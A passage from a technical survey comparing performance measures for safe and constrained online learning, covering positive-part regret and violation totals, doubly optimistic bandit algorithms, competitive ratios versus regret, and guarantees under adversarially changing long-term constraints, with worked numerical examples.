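In the running example, the comparator is the mixture of B and C that earns about 0.718 per round, and λ* is 0.91, the value at which the price-based learner was indifferent between B and C. Each play of C earns 0.91 × 0.20 = 0.182 more than the comparator, so Bold's 80 plays of C can hide about 14.5 units of regret. The general bound is much looser, at 16/0.08 = 200.

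Pandit and colleagues' algorithm sets its penalty on cost using only current estimates, choosing the lowest penalty that brings the estimated cost within the limit. For a fixed number of actions, its positive-part regret and violation both grow like √T, apart from a factor for the difficulty of predicting rewards and costs. The regret bound is inversely proportional to ρ, while the violation bound doesn't depend on it.

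They tested the algorithm on choosing controllers for a simulated drone and a simulated building. Its total violation was between one-ninth and one-sixth that of two methods whose penalty weights depend on accumulated slack. On the drone task it also had the lowest positive-part regret, 57 compared with 94 and 88. The other two methods' weights started at zero and took about 10,000 episodes to settle, and more than half of their violation occurred during that period.

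Another test on the building shows why regret should be reported with a violation total. Pandit and colleagues capped the price at 0.1, well below the 0.31 needed to keep discomfort within its limit of 10 units a day. Discomfort stayed near 29 units a day. The learner's average loss, a measure of energy use, was 0.057, compared with 0.099 for the best permitted policy. Its regret was therefore negative, and taking positive parts would only have raised it to about zero.

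### What can cancel within a single round

Summing only the positive part of each round's excess risk stops safe rounds from offsetting unsafe ones, but a safe action can still offset a harmful one within a round if the policy chooses between them at random. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two actions, one that earns 0.5 and is harmless and one that earns 1 and always does harm. If the limit of 0.10 applies to the expected risk of the random choice, the best policy chooses the harmful action with probability 0.10. Its expected risk is exactly at the limit in every round, so its positive-part total is zero. If the score is based on the actions played instead, the same policy is unsafe in about 100 of 1,000 rounds and exceeds the limit by 0.90 in each, for a total of about 90.

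Simulations confirm that this makes a large difference. Chen and colleagues ran two algorithms designed for average or expected risk on a problem that should have favored them, because its best policy always plays one safe action. Over 50,000 rounds, each played unsafe actions at least 8,000 times. Chen and colleagues' own algorithm, designed to limit the risk of each action, played them about 550 times.

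Similar averaging occurs in a constrained Markov decision process, where V_c adds up the costs of a whole episode, so a cautious step can offset a dangerous one. It also occurs in the basic version of the contextual model, where a policy may exceed the limit for one group of patients if it stays below the limit for another. Pandit and colleagues also prove their bounds for a version in which the limit applies in every context, if each context has a safe option with slack.

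With several limits, the total also depends on the order of operations. Suppose a learner exceeds one limit by 0.10 in odd-numbered rounds and another by 0.10 in even-numbered rounds. Efroni and colleagues add up the excesses for each limit separately and report the largest total, which is 50 after 1,000 rounds. Chen and colleagues, in their work on linear bandits, take the largest excess in each round and then add these up, which gives 100. If each limit protects a different organ, the second figure better describes what happened to the patients.

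### Optimism about both reward and risk

The bandit algorithms of Chen and colleagues accept some breaches in exchange for faster learning. They are doubly optimistic, judging reward by the upper end of its confidence interval and risk by the lower end. They need no default. Chen and colleagues use a combined score, the larger of the reward shortfall and the excess risk. It rises with every unsafe play, whatever the reward, but a small breach adds little.

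They prove that both this score and the unsafe-round count grow only logarithmically with the length of the run, T. The algorithm plays an action that exceeds the limit by Γ about (log T)/Γ² times before dropping it. It plays action C about 80 times in 1,000 rounds, and only about 140 times in a million. They also prove that any algorithm that learns reliably on all such problems needs at least a logarithmic number of plays. For actions that are both unsafe and low in reward, this lower bound and the upper bound differ by at most a factor of two.

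A mildly unsafe action can do more total harm than a very unsafe one because it takes far more unsafe rounds to detect. If C's risk were 0.11 instead of 0.30, the learner would need about 40,000 plays to rule it out, by the same calculation. The total excess would be about 400, compared with 28 for the original C.

Chen and colleagues worked around this problem when they simulated five doses of an arthritis drug, using the efficacy and infection rates reported in a trial. They set the limit on infections at 0.21 rather than 0.20 because the 150 mg dose, with a rate of 0.209, would be barely unsafe under the lower limit. With a limit of 0.20, they estimate, it would take about 100,000 rounds for that dose to fall below a third of the plays. Playing it in a third of those rounds would add about 33,000 to the unsafe-round count but only about 300 to the positive-part total. Chen and colleagues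 conclude that the count is a less reasonable measure than their combined score.

### The lower bound for doses on a continuous scale

Logarithmic results depend on having a fixed list of actions. In the linear model of Chen and colleagues, an action is a combination of quantities, such as the doses of several drugs. Reward and risk are again weighted sums with unknown weights. The permitted combinations form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners, and the best one is at a corner. A learner that knew all the limits would only have to compare a finite number of corners, but when limits are unknown it also has to find out exactly where the corners are.

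Suppose a learner chooses the dose of a single drug in each round. The reward equals the dose, the risk is the dose times an unknown slope, and the risk limit is 0.25. The slope is either 0.495 or 0.505, so the best safe dose is about 0.505 or 0.495, respectively. If the noise in each observation has a standard deviation of 1, 10,000 rounds aren't enough to tell the two cases apart reliably. A learner that settles on a dose of 0.50 loses about 0.005 in reward per round if the slope is lower, and exceeds the limit by 0.0025 per round if it is higher. Over 10,000 rounds, the total is about 50 units of regret or 25 units of excess. A different dose would reduce one only by increasing the other.

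Chen and colleagues prove this formally. For every algorithm, there is a problem on which either the expected positive-part regret or the expected positive-part violation is at least of order √T, even if every wrong corner is clearly bad, so no learner can keep both totals logarithmic on all such problems.

However, the choice of algorithm determines which total grows. The cautious algorithms described earlier have no violations and regret of order √T. The doubly optimistic algorithm for this model, DOSLB, has positive-part regret of order log² T and violations of order √T. Once it identifies which limits matter, it tends to choose actions slightly beyond them, which earn at least as much as the safe optimum. It may therefore be unsafe in most rounds, but by smaller and smaller amounts. *Constrained learning in the bandit setting* (Chen, 2024) extends the approach to generalized linear models,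 in which the outcome depends on the weighted sum through a curve instead of a straight line.

Chen and colleagues defend these small breaches by arguing that engineers build safety factors into their limits and that patients barely notice a slight excess. They therefore also report a total that counts only the part of each excess above a tolerance ε. For any fixed tolerance, this total grows like log² T, as the regret does. But the regret comparison favors the learner, because the comparator must still obey the original limit. In their simulated problem, the safe optimum earns 2.00 per round. If the comparator were also allowed a tolerance of 0.05, it would earn 2.10 per round, or 1,000 more over 10,000 rounds. If the extra 0.05 is harmless, the operator should raise the limit and measure regret against 2.10.

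### Which behavior does each measure favor?

Suppose two learners keep their risk exactly at the limit of 0.10 except when they breach it. One breaches it in 90 rounds, with a risk of 0.11 each time. The other breaches it in a single round, with a risk of 1.00, which means certain harm.

| Behavior over 1,000 rounds | Signed total | Positive-part total | Unsafe rounds | Largest excess | Expected harms |
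|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 small breaches | 0.90 | 0.90 | 90 | 0.01 | 100.9 |
| One large breach | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | 100.9 |
| Careful | −32 | 0 | 0 | none | 68 |
| Default | −80 | 0 | 0 | none | 20 |

The learner that exposed one patient to certain harm scores better on the unsafe-round count. The two totals are the same for both learners, which is reasonable if every harm is equally bad and only the number of harms matters. It is less reasonable for a dose or a temperature, where one large excess can do much more damage than 90 small ones. Reporting the largest excess next to the positive-part total would distinguish one large excess from many small ones. All these figures use true risks, which an evaluator outside a simulation can only estimate.

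No learner in the table does better than Default on any violation measure, and Default achieves this by never exploring. Careful ties with Default on the positive-part total and the unsafe-round count, but the signed total ranks Default higher because slack lowers that total. A learner that played a worthless action with no risk would score even better, at −100.

Chen and colleagues measured a less extreme case of the same problem when they compared DOSLB with Safe-LTS, an algorithm that plays only actions it has certified as safe. Over 10,000 rounds, Safe-LTS had no violations but an average regret of over 7,000, more than a third of the 20,000 that the safe optimum would have earned. Its signed violation total was about −3,000, so it was still playing far inside the limit. DOSLB's violation total was about 800, and it earned slightly more than the safe optimum. On this problem, Safe-LTS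 is the better choice only if a unit of excess risk is at least as bad as losing about nine units of reward.

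## What does a competitive ratio reward that regret does not?

Regret and the violation totals are differences, so an excess of 9 counts the same whether the comparator's total was 1 or 1,000. A competitive ratio measures that excess relative to the comparator's total. MIT's *Competitive Analysis* (2006), a set of course notes, introduces the idea through ski rental. A skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 10, without knowing how many days they will ski. Someone who knew the number of days d in advance would pay the smaller of d and 10.

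Suppose the skier rents at first and buys on day i. The worst outcome is that the skiing ends on the day of the purchase:

| Day of purchase | Worst-case cost | Optimum's cost | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 5 | 14 | 5 | 2.8 | 9 |
| 10 | 19 | 10 | 1.9 | 9 |
| 20 | 29 | 10 | 2.9 | 19 |
| Never | no limit | 10 | no limit | no limit |

Buying on day 10 never costs more than 1.9 times the optimum, and no other purchase day guarantees a lower ratio. This limits the loss from both possible errors, buying skis that go unused and renting long after a purchase would have paid off. Every purchase day from 1 to 10 has the same worst-case difference from the optimum, 9, so the difference gives no reason to prefer day 10 among them.

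Both columns use the same comparator, an optimum that either buys on day 1 or never buys, but regret subtracts its cost while the ratio divides by it. Wasting 9 therefore raises the ratio more when the skier needed to spend only 1 than when they needed to spend 10. As a result, the ratio favors putting off an expensive commitment until the rent already paid is close to the purchase price.

The skier can get a better guarantee by choosing the purchase day at random. If the skier buys on day 5 with probability 0.39 and on day 10 otherwise, the expected cost is at most about 1.70 times the optimum. This assumes that the last day of skiing doesn't depend on the random choice.

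Neither score reflects how likely each error is. Suppose 99% of skiers ski for 100 days and 1% give up after one. Buying on day 1 costs 10, while buying on day 10 costs 18.8 on average. Yet buying on day 10 has the better competitive ratio, and would still have it if the percentages were reversed. The worst-case difference has the same defect, so the defect comes from taking the worst case rather than from dividing.

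### Ratios depend on where zero lies

Adding a constant to every reward leaves regret unchanged but can change a ratio completely. In the running example, B is the comparator, Default always plays A, and Careful plays A 200 times and B 800 times:

| Reward scale | Default's share of B's total | Careful's share | Default's regret | Careful's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.71 | 0.94 | 200 | 40 |
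| 10 added to every reward | 0.98 | 0.996 | 200 | 40 |
| 0.50 subtracted from every reward | 0 | 0.80 | 200 | 40 |

The same thing happens in ski rental if the skier also pays 100 for the journey. The worst-case ratio falls from 10 to 1.09 for buying on day 1, and from 1.9 to 1.08 for buying on day 10. The decision hasn't changed, but the ratios now show almost no advantage to waiting.

Counting in cents instead of dollars multiplies regret by 100 but leaves the competitive ratio unchanged. A ratio suits quantities with a natural zero, such as money spent or patients cured. It suits a reward function less well if the designer could just as easily have added 10 to every reward, because that would change the ratio.

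The default's earnings are a reasonable zero point for measuring caution. Measured from there, Careful captured 80% of the available improvement, as the last row of the table shows. But this fraction is undefined when the default is already the best safe action, because no improvement is available.

The ratio has a similar problem with costs when the optimal cost is close to zero. *A New Measure for the Study of On-Line Algorithms* (Ben-David and Borodin, 1994) gives the example of insuring a car against theft for $5 a month. If nobody steals the car, the optimal choice was to buy no insurance and pay nothing, so the insured driver's ratio is infinite. The usual definition allows the algorithm a fixed extra cost, which would cover a single fee but not a premium that continues forever.

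Now suppose the car is worth $20,000 and the optimum buys cover only in months when a theft occurs. An uninsured driver loses $20,000 in a month when the optimum pays $5, a ratio of 4,000. An insured driver's ratio is infinite, because the driver pays a premium even in months without a theft, when the optimum pays nothing. The competitive ratio therefore ranks going uninsured above buying insurance. Although it favors hedging in ski rental, it can penalize hedging when the hedge has a running cost and the optimum might pay nothing.

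### A comparator that changes its action

In *Competitive ratio versus regret minimization*, Daniely and Mansour (2019) name one major difference between the scores besides the division, which is that the competitive ratio uses a changing comparator. This difference doesn't affect the running example, where the rewards never change and repeating B is the best a learner can do with safe actions.

The difference between the two measures matters when conditions change. Suppose one action earns 1 in odd rounds and nothing in even rounds, and a second action does the reverse. Over 1,000 rounds, either action earns 500, but switching every round earns 1,000. A learner that always plays the first action has zero regret, but a competitive ratio of 0.5 against switching every round. Regret leaves out the reward lost by not adapting because it compares the learner with the best single action.

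One could also subtract the changing comparator's cost from the algorithm's cost, which gives what Andrew and colleagues call the competitive difference. However, Vaze notes in *Online Algorithms* that no algorithm can keep this difference sublinear for most online problems of interest, and presents the competitive ratio as the weaker goal researchers adopt instead.

Another option is to penalize the comparator more for switching. In the α-unfair competitive ratio, the penalty for each change of action is α times as large for the optimum as for the learner. When α = 1, the comparator is the ordinary optimum that can change actions. As α grows, it switches less, and in the limit it becomes a fixed action.

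### Why low regret can conflict with a low ratio

Andrew and colleagues asked whether one algorithm could do well on both regret and competitive ratio. They studied smoothed online convex optimization, in which a learner picks a point in every round and incurs an operating cost there and a switching cost for the distance it moved. In a data center, for example, the operating cost comes from keeping servers running and the switching cost from turning them on and off. Known algorithms did well on only one of the two measures. Online gradient descent has regret of order √T but an unbounded competitive ratio, while Lazy Capacity Provisioning has a cost of at most three times the optimum but linear regret.

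No algorithm can have both sublinear regret and a constant competitive ratio, even when costs are linear and the learner only chooses a position between 0 and 1. The reason depends on when the learner sees the costs.

If the learner must move before seeing the costs, an opponent can always set a cost of 20 at the end nearer to the learner and zero at the other end. The learner then incurs a cost of at least 10 per round on average. So does a comparator that stays in the middle, which means low regret is still possible. The changing optimum goes to the zero-cost end every time and incurs at most 1 for the move. Every learner therefore has a competitive ratio of at least about 10, whatever its regret. The opponent can make the ratio arbitrarily large by raising the cost at the nearer end, so no learner can guarantee a bounded ratio.

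Another problem is that regret researchers usually have the learner act before it sees the cost, while competitive-ratio researchers have it act afterward. If the free end alternates between 0 and 1, the ideal positions under one convention are one round off under the other, which makes them as bad as possible.

Another version removes this mismatch by letting the learner see the costs before it moves and by including switching in both scores. The opponent divides the run into segments. In each segment, position 1 is free for up to 80 rounds while position 0 costs 0.5 per round. Position 0 is then free for at least twice as long, so the best fixed position is 0.

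- If the learner stays near 0 for all 80 rounds, it pays about 40. The optimum moves to 1 and back and pays 2, which gives a ratio of about 20.
- If the learner starts moving toward 1, the opponent makes 0 the free end again. The learner has paid for a move it didn't need, so it has lost a little to the comparator that stayed at 0. If this happens in a constant fraction of segments, these losses add up to linear regret.

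The ratio thus penalizes a learner for staying put when conditions might have changed for good, while regret penalizes it for responding to a change that didn't last. Andrew and colleagues conclude that two differences between the scores, timing and the changing comparator, can each cause the conflict. The choice between subtraction and division does not explain it, since the competitive difference, which uses subtraction, also conflicts with regret in the first two versions.

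They also offer a compromise for one-dimensional problems, an algorithm called Randomly Biased Greedy. For each position, it works out the lowest cost at which it could have handled all the rounds so far and ended there. It adds a random bias, drawn once at the start, and moves to the position with the lowest total. To reduce regret, the designer gives it a switching cost θ times the real one, which makes it more reluctant to move. Its ratio is then 1 + θ and its regret is of order T/θ or θ, whichever is larger. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants in the regret bound, that gives:

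| θ | Competitive ratio | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 11 | 100,000 |
| 100 | 101 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 1,000 |

If θ grows very slowly with the length of the run, regret is sublinear and the competitive ratio rises as slowly as the designer wants. Both guarantees hold even with the mismatched timing.

### When one algorithm can have both

Daniely and Mansour reach a more optimistic result for metrical task systems, in which the learner moves among a finite number of states and sees the cost of every state before it chooses. They combine any algorithm that has a known competitive ratio with the strategies of staying in one state. The combination does almost as well as the competitive algorithm, and its regret against the best fixed state is at most order √T, up to logarithms. COMPASS-Hedge, described earlier, does something similar with a safe comparator in place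 of the competitive algorithm.

The combined algorithm keeps the original ratio and has low regret over every interval, not just the whole run. Its regret is therefore also low against a comparator that changes state occasionally. With s changes in T rounds, this regret is of order √(sT), again up to logarithmic factors, so it is sublinear as long as changes are rare.

This is hard to reconcile with the last version of the incompatibility theorem. Costs are linear in the two-ended example, so a learner that randomizes between positions 0 and 1 can match the expected cost of any point between them. Two states are therefore enough, and a two-state system has an algorithm with a competitive ratio of 3. Daniely and Mansour's method would then achieve both goals on the problem that is supposed to show they are incompatible. The likely explanation is that the proof by Andrew and colleagues covers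 only learners whose regret is never negative in any segment. A learner that sometimes beats the fixed comparator can use those gains to offset its wasted moves.

According to both results, a learner needs to know the costs before it acts. Chen, Agarwal and colleagues (2015) show in *Online Convex Optimization Using Predictions* that noisy forecasts can be enough. If the forecast errors follow a broad statistical model, their algorithm usually achieves both goals on average while looking only a fixed number of rounds ahead. Berg, Boyar and colleagues (2026) observe in *Complexity Classes for Online Problems with and without Predictions* that most new results on online algorithms include forecasts.

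A safe learner usually has much less information, because it sees only the cost of the action it took, and only afterward. If the costs also change adversarially, a poor competitive ratio may reflect this lack of information rather than caution.

### Proposals for a fairer comparison

Researchers met the same problem in paging, where a computer keeps k pages in fast memory and counts one fault whenever a program requests a page that isn't there. An opponent can always request a missing page, and every deterministic algorithm has a competitive ratio of at least k. *On-Line Problems with Restricted Input* (Favrholdt, 2002) reports that a crude method that periodically empties the whole memory achieves this ratio. Discarding the least recently used page also achieves it, and works far better in practice.

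Ben-David and Borodin show that previewing any finite number of upcoming requests doesn't improve the competitive ratio. An opponent can repeat each request until the preview contains nothing new, and the repetitions add nothing to either side's cost. Because the competitive ratio doesn't reflect the value of this extra information, it is a poor tool for separating ignorance from caution.

One group of remedies restricts the opponent. *Beyond competitive analysis* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 2000) lets it choose only from a set of probability distributions, a model known as the diffuse adversary. Suppose the skier has at least a 90% chance of skiing for ten days or more, and the score is the ratio of expected costs. Buying on day 1 then has a ratio of at most 10/9.1, or 1.10, while buying on day 10 still has a ratio of 1.9. The recommendation reverses because the score now depends partly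 on likelihood. *A Survey of Performance Measures for On-line Algorithms* (Dorrigiv and López-Ortiz, 2005) describes eleven alternatives to the competitive ratio. One of them, loose competitiveness, ignores inputs on which the algorithm's cost is below a threshold and allows poor results for a small share of memory sizes.

Ben-David and Borodin's remedy, the Max/Max ratio, compares the algorithm's highest cost on any input with the optimum's highest cost on any input of the same length. In the insurance example, the optimum's worst case is a theft every month, when it pays $5 a month, as the insured driver does. The insured driver's ratio is therefore 1, and the uninsured driver's is still 4,000. But this measure no longer protects against waste. In ski rental it favors buying on day 1, because the most expensive season for the optimum is a long one. Favrholdt notes that in paging it can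 be close to 1 for every algorithm if programs may request enough different pages.

These measures still compare each algorithm with the offline optimum, and this can hide differences between algorithms. *A Comparison of Performance Measures for Online Algorithms* (2008) found that, for this reason, the competitive ratio and the Max/Max ratio failed to distinguish two algorithms that other measures could distinguish.

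Other remedies give the comparator less information. A robot that doesn't know which way to go to find a door in an endless wall can search a distance of 1 on one side of its starting point, 2 on the other, then 4 on the first side, and so on. The competitive ratio compares it with a robot that already knows where the door is, and the searching robot walks at most nine times as far. The search ratio, also in Dorrigiv and López-Ortiz's survey, uses a comparator that knows the terrain but not where the target is. A similar comparator in safe learning might know how risk varies between similar actions but not which action is best.

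Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou generalize this idea in the comparative ratio, which compares two classes of algorithms with different information. Let 𝒫 be the less informed class and 𝒬 the better informed one:

$$R(\mathcal P,\mathcal Q)=\max_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}\ \max_{\text{inputs }x}\ \frac{\text{cost of }P\text{ on }x}{\text{cost of }Q\text{ on }x}.$$

For each better-informed algorithm Q in 𝒬, the formula takes the lowest worst-case ratio that any less informed P in 𝒫 can achieve against it. The result is the largest of these ratios. If 𝒬 contains every offline algorithm, this is the best competitive ratio that any algorithm in 𝒫 can achieve. With a smaller 𝒬, it measures how much a particular piece of information helps. In paging with room for k pages, the result is min{k, ℓ} when algorithms in 𝒫 see only the current request and those in 𝒬 see ℓ requests, including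 the current one. With room for 100 pages, seeing four more requests gives a ratio of 5, whereas the competitive ratio is 100 with or without them.

### Which comparison isolates the cost of caution?

The comparative ratio measures the cost of ignorance, because its two classes differ in what they know. To measure caution, the evaluator should keep the information the same and vary what the algorithms may do. In the earlier example with an uncertain action B, 100 plays of the weak but safe option D settle whether B is safe. Suppose that 100 plays of B itself would settle it too. Over 1,000 rounds the totals are:

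| Strategy | Knows B's risk at the start | May try B before it is proved safe | Total if B is safe | Total if B is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed oracle | yes | no | 700 | 500 |
| Test with B | no | yes | 700 | 520 |
| Test with D | no | no | 660 | 480 |
| Always play A | no | no | 500 | 500 |

The two testing strategies have the same information and differ only in whether they may try B before they know it is safe. The safety rule therefore accounts for the gap between them, which is 40 in both cases. If B is dangerous, the rule prevents 100 unsafe rounds. If B is safe, the learner that always plays A loses a further 160 compared with testing D. The rule allowed that test, so this loss comes from the learner's own caution.

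Differences work better than ratios here. The rule lowers total reward by 40 whether or not B is safe, but the ratios are 1.06 and 1.08, and adding 10 to every reward would bring both close to 1.

Judging the learner by its worst case would still be a mistake, because testing with D would score better even when B is almost certainly unsafe. Always playing A falls 200 short of the oracle at worst, while testing falls at most 40 short. The evaluator can avoid this problem without an exact prior by restricting the possible probabilities, as in the diffuse adversary model. If the evaluator is confident only that B's chance of being safe is below 1/9, the break-even point found earlier, the learner is justified in refusing to test.

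## Which score can be met when the constraints change over time?

In most of the examples so far, an action's risk stayed the same from round to round. In practice, it may depend on conditions the learner doesn't control. *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* (Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu, 2009) gives the example of a computer that saves power by switching off its processor for part of every 16-millisecond interval. This causes a delay only if the user or a device needs the processor while it is off. The controller must save as much power as it can while keeping the average number of delays below a limit.

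A long-term constraint limits the signed violation total, so rounds below the limit offset rounds above it. The natural comparator is the best fixed action, or fixed random mixture of actions, that satisfies the same constraint over the whole run. If rewards and risks follow fixed distributions, a learner can keep both its regret and its violation total at order √T over T rounds. Mannor and colleagues proved that if an opponent chooses the rewards and risks, no learner can guarantee that both totals are sublinear.

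### A game with no good strategy

Their proof uses a game with two actions, here called Fast and Slow, and two kinds of round, here called easy and hard. The learner chooses an action before it knows whether the round is easy or hard. A negative excess is called slack.

| Action | Reward in an easy round | Excess in an easy round | Reward in a hard round | Excess in a hard round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
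| Fast | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Slow | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Fast always earns more, but it exceeds the limit in hard rounds. If at most half the rounds are hard, always playing Fast satisfies the constraint and earns 1 per round. If every round is hard, the best permitted strategy plays Fast half the time and earns 0 per round on average.

The opponent repeats the following steps:

1. It makes rounds hard for as long as Fast accounts for more than three quarters of the learner's plays so far.
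2. Once that share has fallen to three quarters, it makes the same number of rounds easy.
3. It returns to step 1, beginning with at least one hard round.

A learner that keeps playing Fast more than three quarters of the time faces hard rounds forever. Its average excess is then at least 0.5 per round, so its total violation grows linearly. If its share of Fast falls to three quarters or less, the opponent switches to easy rounds and ends the cycle when exactly half of all rounds have been hard. At that point, the comparator that always plays Fast has satisfied the constraint and earned 1 per round. The easy rounds began no earlier than halfway through the run, and the learner had played Fast at most three quarters of the time before them. Even if it played Fast in every easy round, it has played Fast at most seven eighths of the time overall, so its average reward is at most 7/8. Its regret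 is therefore at least T/8 at the end of every cycle, which is not sublinear.

For example, suppose a learner plays Fast for 300 rounds and then Slow for 100, all of them hard. It has earned 200, and its total excess is 200. The opponent then makes the next 400 rounds easy, and the learner plays Fast throughout, ending with a reward of 600 and 200 units of slack. Always playing Fast would have earned 800 with a total excess of zero, so the learner's regret is 200. But this comparator exceeded the limit in each of the first 400 rounds and relied on slack that came later. A learner that did the same would have been gambling, because nothing it had seen showed that easy rounds would follow.

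Using the positive-part total wouldn't help the learner, since that total is never smaller than the signed one. The result requires the excess to depend on both the action and the conditions. Mannor and colleagues show that if the excess depends on the action alone, a learner can match the comparator even when an opponent chooses the rewards. The same is true if it depends only on the conditions, provided the constraint can be satisfied at all.

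They also work out how much a learner can guarantee. Let q be the share of hard rounds. The comparator's average reward is

$$r^*(q)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } q\le \tfrac12,\\[2pt] \tfrac12+\tfrac{1}{2q}-q & \text{if } q\ge\tfrac12.\end{cases}$$

A learner can attain the highest convex curve that lies on or below this one. In the game, that curve is the straight line 1 − q, so when half the rounds are hard, the learner can guarantee an average of 0.5, while the comparator averages 1. With a single constraint, no learner can guarantee a higher curve. One way to attain it is to forecast the opponent's next move and play the best permitted response to the forecast. The forecasts must be calibrated, meaning that events forecast at 30% happen about 30% of the time. Mannor and colleagues knew of no efficient way to produce such forecasts in general, so they tested simpler methods on the processor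 problem.

### Keeping the comparator and accepting a ratio

Later researchers looked for a guarantee that would hold in every such game. Castiglioni, Celli and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Framework for Online Optimization with Long-Term Constraints*, keep the comparator that satisfies the constraints over the whole run, but they guarantee only a fraction of its reward. The fraction depends on the feasibility margin ρ, which in this setting is the slack that some fixed strategy has in every round. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and excesses between −1 and 1, their algorithm earns at least

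$$\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}\times\text{comparator's total reward}\;-\;\text{an error of order }\frac{\sqrt T}{\rho},$$

and its signed violation total is of the same order as the error.

A short calculation shows where the fraction comes from. Suppose a learner plays the comparator's strategy with probability ρ/(1+ρ) and the strategy with slack ρ the rest of the time. Even if the comparator's strategy has the largest possible excess, 1, the expected excess is

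$$\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}\times 1+\frac{1}{1+\rho}\times(-\rho)=0.$$

The mixture therefore stays within the limit in every round, whatever the conditions, and earns at least ρ/(1+ρ) of the comparator's reward. This is the same idea as mixing a new action with a safe default. A real learner doesn't know the comparator's strategy in advance, and the error term covers what it loses while learning.

The algorithm works in two phases. At first it adjusts a penalty on violations as it learns, much like the learners described earlier. It also tracks whether the remaining rounds would provide enough slack to cover its excess so far. If the excess gets too large, it stops pursuing reward and spends the rest of the run reducing the excess. It needs a lower bound on ρ to know when to switch. When constraints follow a fixed distribution, the learner can estimate such a bound in about √T rounds. It can't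 do this against an opponent, because a margin that is large in the early rounds may shrink later.

In *No-Regret is not enough! Bandits with General Constraints through Adaptive Regret Minimization*, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Celli (2024) prove that the corresponding competitive ratio, 1 + 1/ρ, is the best possible. Their proof compares two cases that are identical in the first half. For example, with 1,000 rounds and ρ = 0.5, there are two actions, Risky and Safe. In each of the first 500 rounds, Risky earns 1 with an excess of 1, and Safe earns nothing and has slack of 0.5.

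- In case A, Risky earns nothing in the second half but has slack of 1, while Safe stays the same. Always playing Risky satisfies the constraint exactly and earns 500.
- In case B, Risky stays the same in the second half, but Safe's slack almost disappears. A learner that is over the limit at round 500 has no way to make up for it.

The learner can't tell the cases apart during the first half, so it must be close to the limit or below it by round 500. If it plays Risky n times in those rounds, n can be at most 0.5 × (500 − n), which is about 167. In case A, those plays provide all its reward, which is one third of the comparator's 500. With ρ = 0.1, the maximum is about 45 plays, or one eleventh of the comparator's reward.

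Much of this loss comes from the learner not knowing how long the slack will last. If it knew that Safe would keep its slack of 0.5 to the end, it could play Risky about 333 times in the first half and make up for the excess in the second.

Bernasconi and colleagues obtain the same ratio against a stronger comparator, the best fixed strategy with no constraint at all. They can do so because the mixing calculation holds whether or not the comparator satisfies the constraint. With this comparator, however, the loss can come from the constraint itself rather than from the learner's ignorance or caution. Suppose Risky earns 1 with an excess of 1 in all 1,000 rounds and Safe always has slack of 0.5. The unconstrained comparator earns 1,000, while a learner that satisfies the constraint can earn only about 333. The ratio is again 3, but the best permitted strategy also earns only about 333, so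 the constraint accounts for the whole loss.

### Why the ratio is lower for spending budgets

When the only constraint is a spending budget, the ratio is slightly better: 1/ρ, where ρ is the budget per round and each action uses at most 1 unit. Researchers study this setting as bandits with knapsacks, in which actions use up a limited resource and the learner can always do nothing, which uses none.

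| ρ | General constraint: guaranteed fraction | General constraint: ratio | Spending budget: guaranteed fraction | Spending budget: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | all | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 3 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1/11 | 11 | 1/10 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 1/101 | 101 | 1/100 | 100 |

The difference comes from how the constraints are scaled. With a budget of 0.5 per round, an action that costs 1 exceeds the allowance by only 0.5, whereas under a general constraint with the same slack the excess can be 1. Castiglioni and colleagues rescale the budget problem so that its largest excess is also 1. For a budget of ρ per round, the slack then becomes ρ/(1 − ρ), and their formula gives exactly ρ. Comparing two such ratios therefore requires checking how each paper scales its constraint.

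The constant ratio also requires a budget that grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. Without such a budget, the best possible ratio against an opponent grows with the logarithm of T, according to Bernasconi and colleagues.

An advertiser's spending rule may be a minimum return on investment rather than a budget. Under such a rule, a good purchase creates slack for later ones. The general result covers these rules if some bidding strategy always has slack.

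### What it costs not to know the margin

Bernasconi and colleagues also removed the need to know ρ. Their learner combines two algorithms, one that chooses actions and one that sets the penalty for violations. They show that low regret over the whole run isn't enough for either algorithm. In their example, one action gives a reward of 1 per round in the first third of the run, and another does so in the second third. In the last third, both give no reward and exceed the limit, while a different action stays safe throughout the run. A learner that follows the rewards through the first two thirds collects twice as much as any fixed action, so it can keep breaking the limit for the last third and still have no regret, even when the score subtracts a penalty for violations. Bernasconi and colleagues prevent this by requiring both algorithms to have low regret over every interval, which forces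 the learner to respond when conditions change.

Not knowing the margin makes the error term much larger. With one constraint and K actions, the error is of order √(KT)/ρ², compared with √(KT)/ρ for the earlier algorithm when it has a good lower bound on ρ. For example, with two actions, a million rounds and ρ = 0.1, the comparator can earn at most 1,000,000, and the guarantee is one eleventh of what it earns, at most about 91,000, minus the error. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the error is about 14,000 with a good lower bound and 141,000 without one, so without the bound the guarantee doesn't rule out a reward of zero.

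A similar ratio holds in constrained Markov decision processes. *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Long-Term Constraints* (Germano, Stradi and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that guarantees a fraction ρ/(L + ρ) of the comparator's reward, where L is the number of steps in an episode and ρ is the slack over the whole episode. With ten steps and a total slack of 1, the fraction is one eleventh, the same as for a slack of 0.1 per round in the simpler setting. This algorithm doesn't need to know ρ either.

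### Weakening the comparator

Other research keeps regret as the score but restricts the comparator to fixed actions that satisfy the constraint in every round. This removes the comparator's advantage in the Fast and Slow game, because it can no longer exceed the limit early and rely on later slack. Each constraint the learner sees also rules out some comparators permanently, so the learner can concentrate on the actions that have satisfied every constraint so far.

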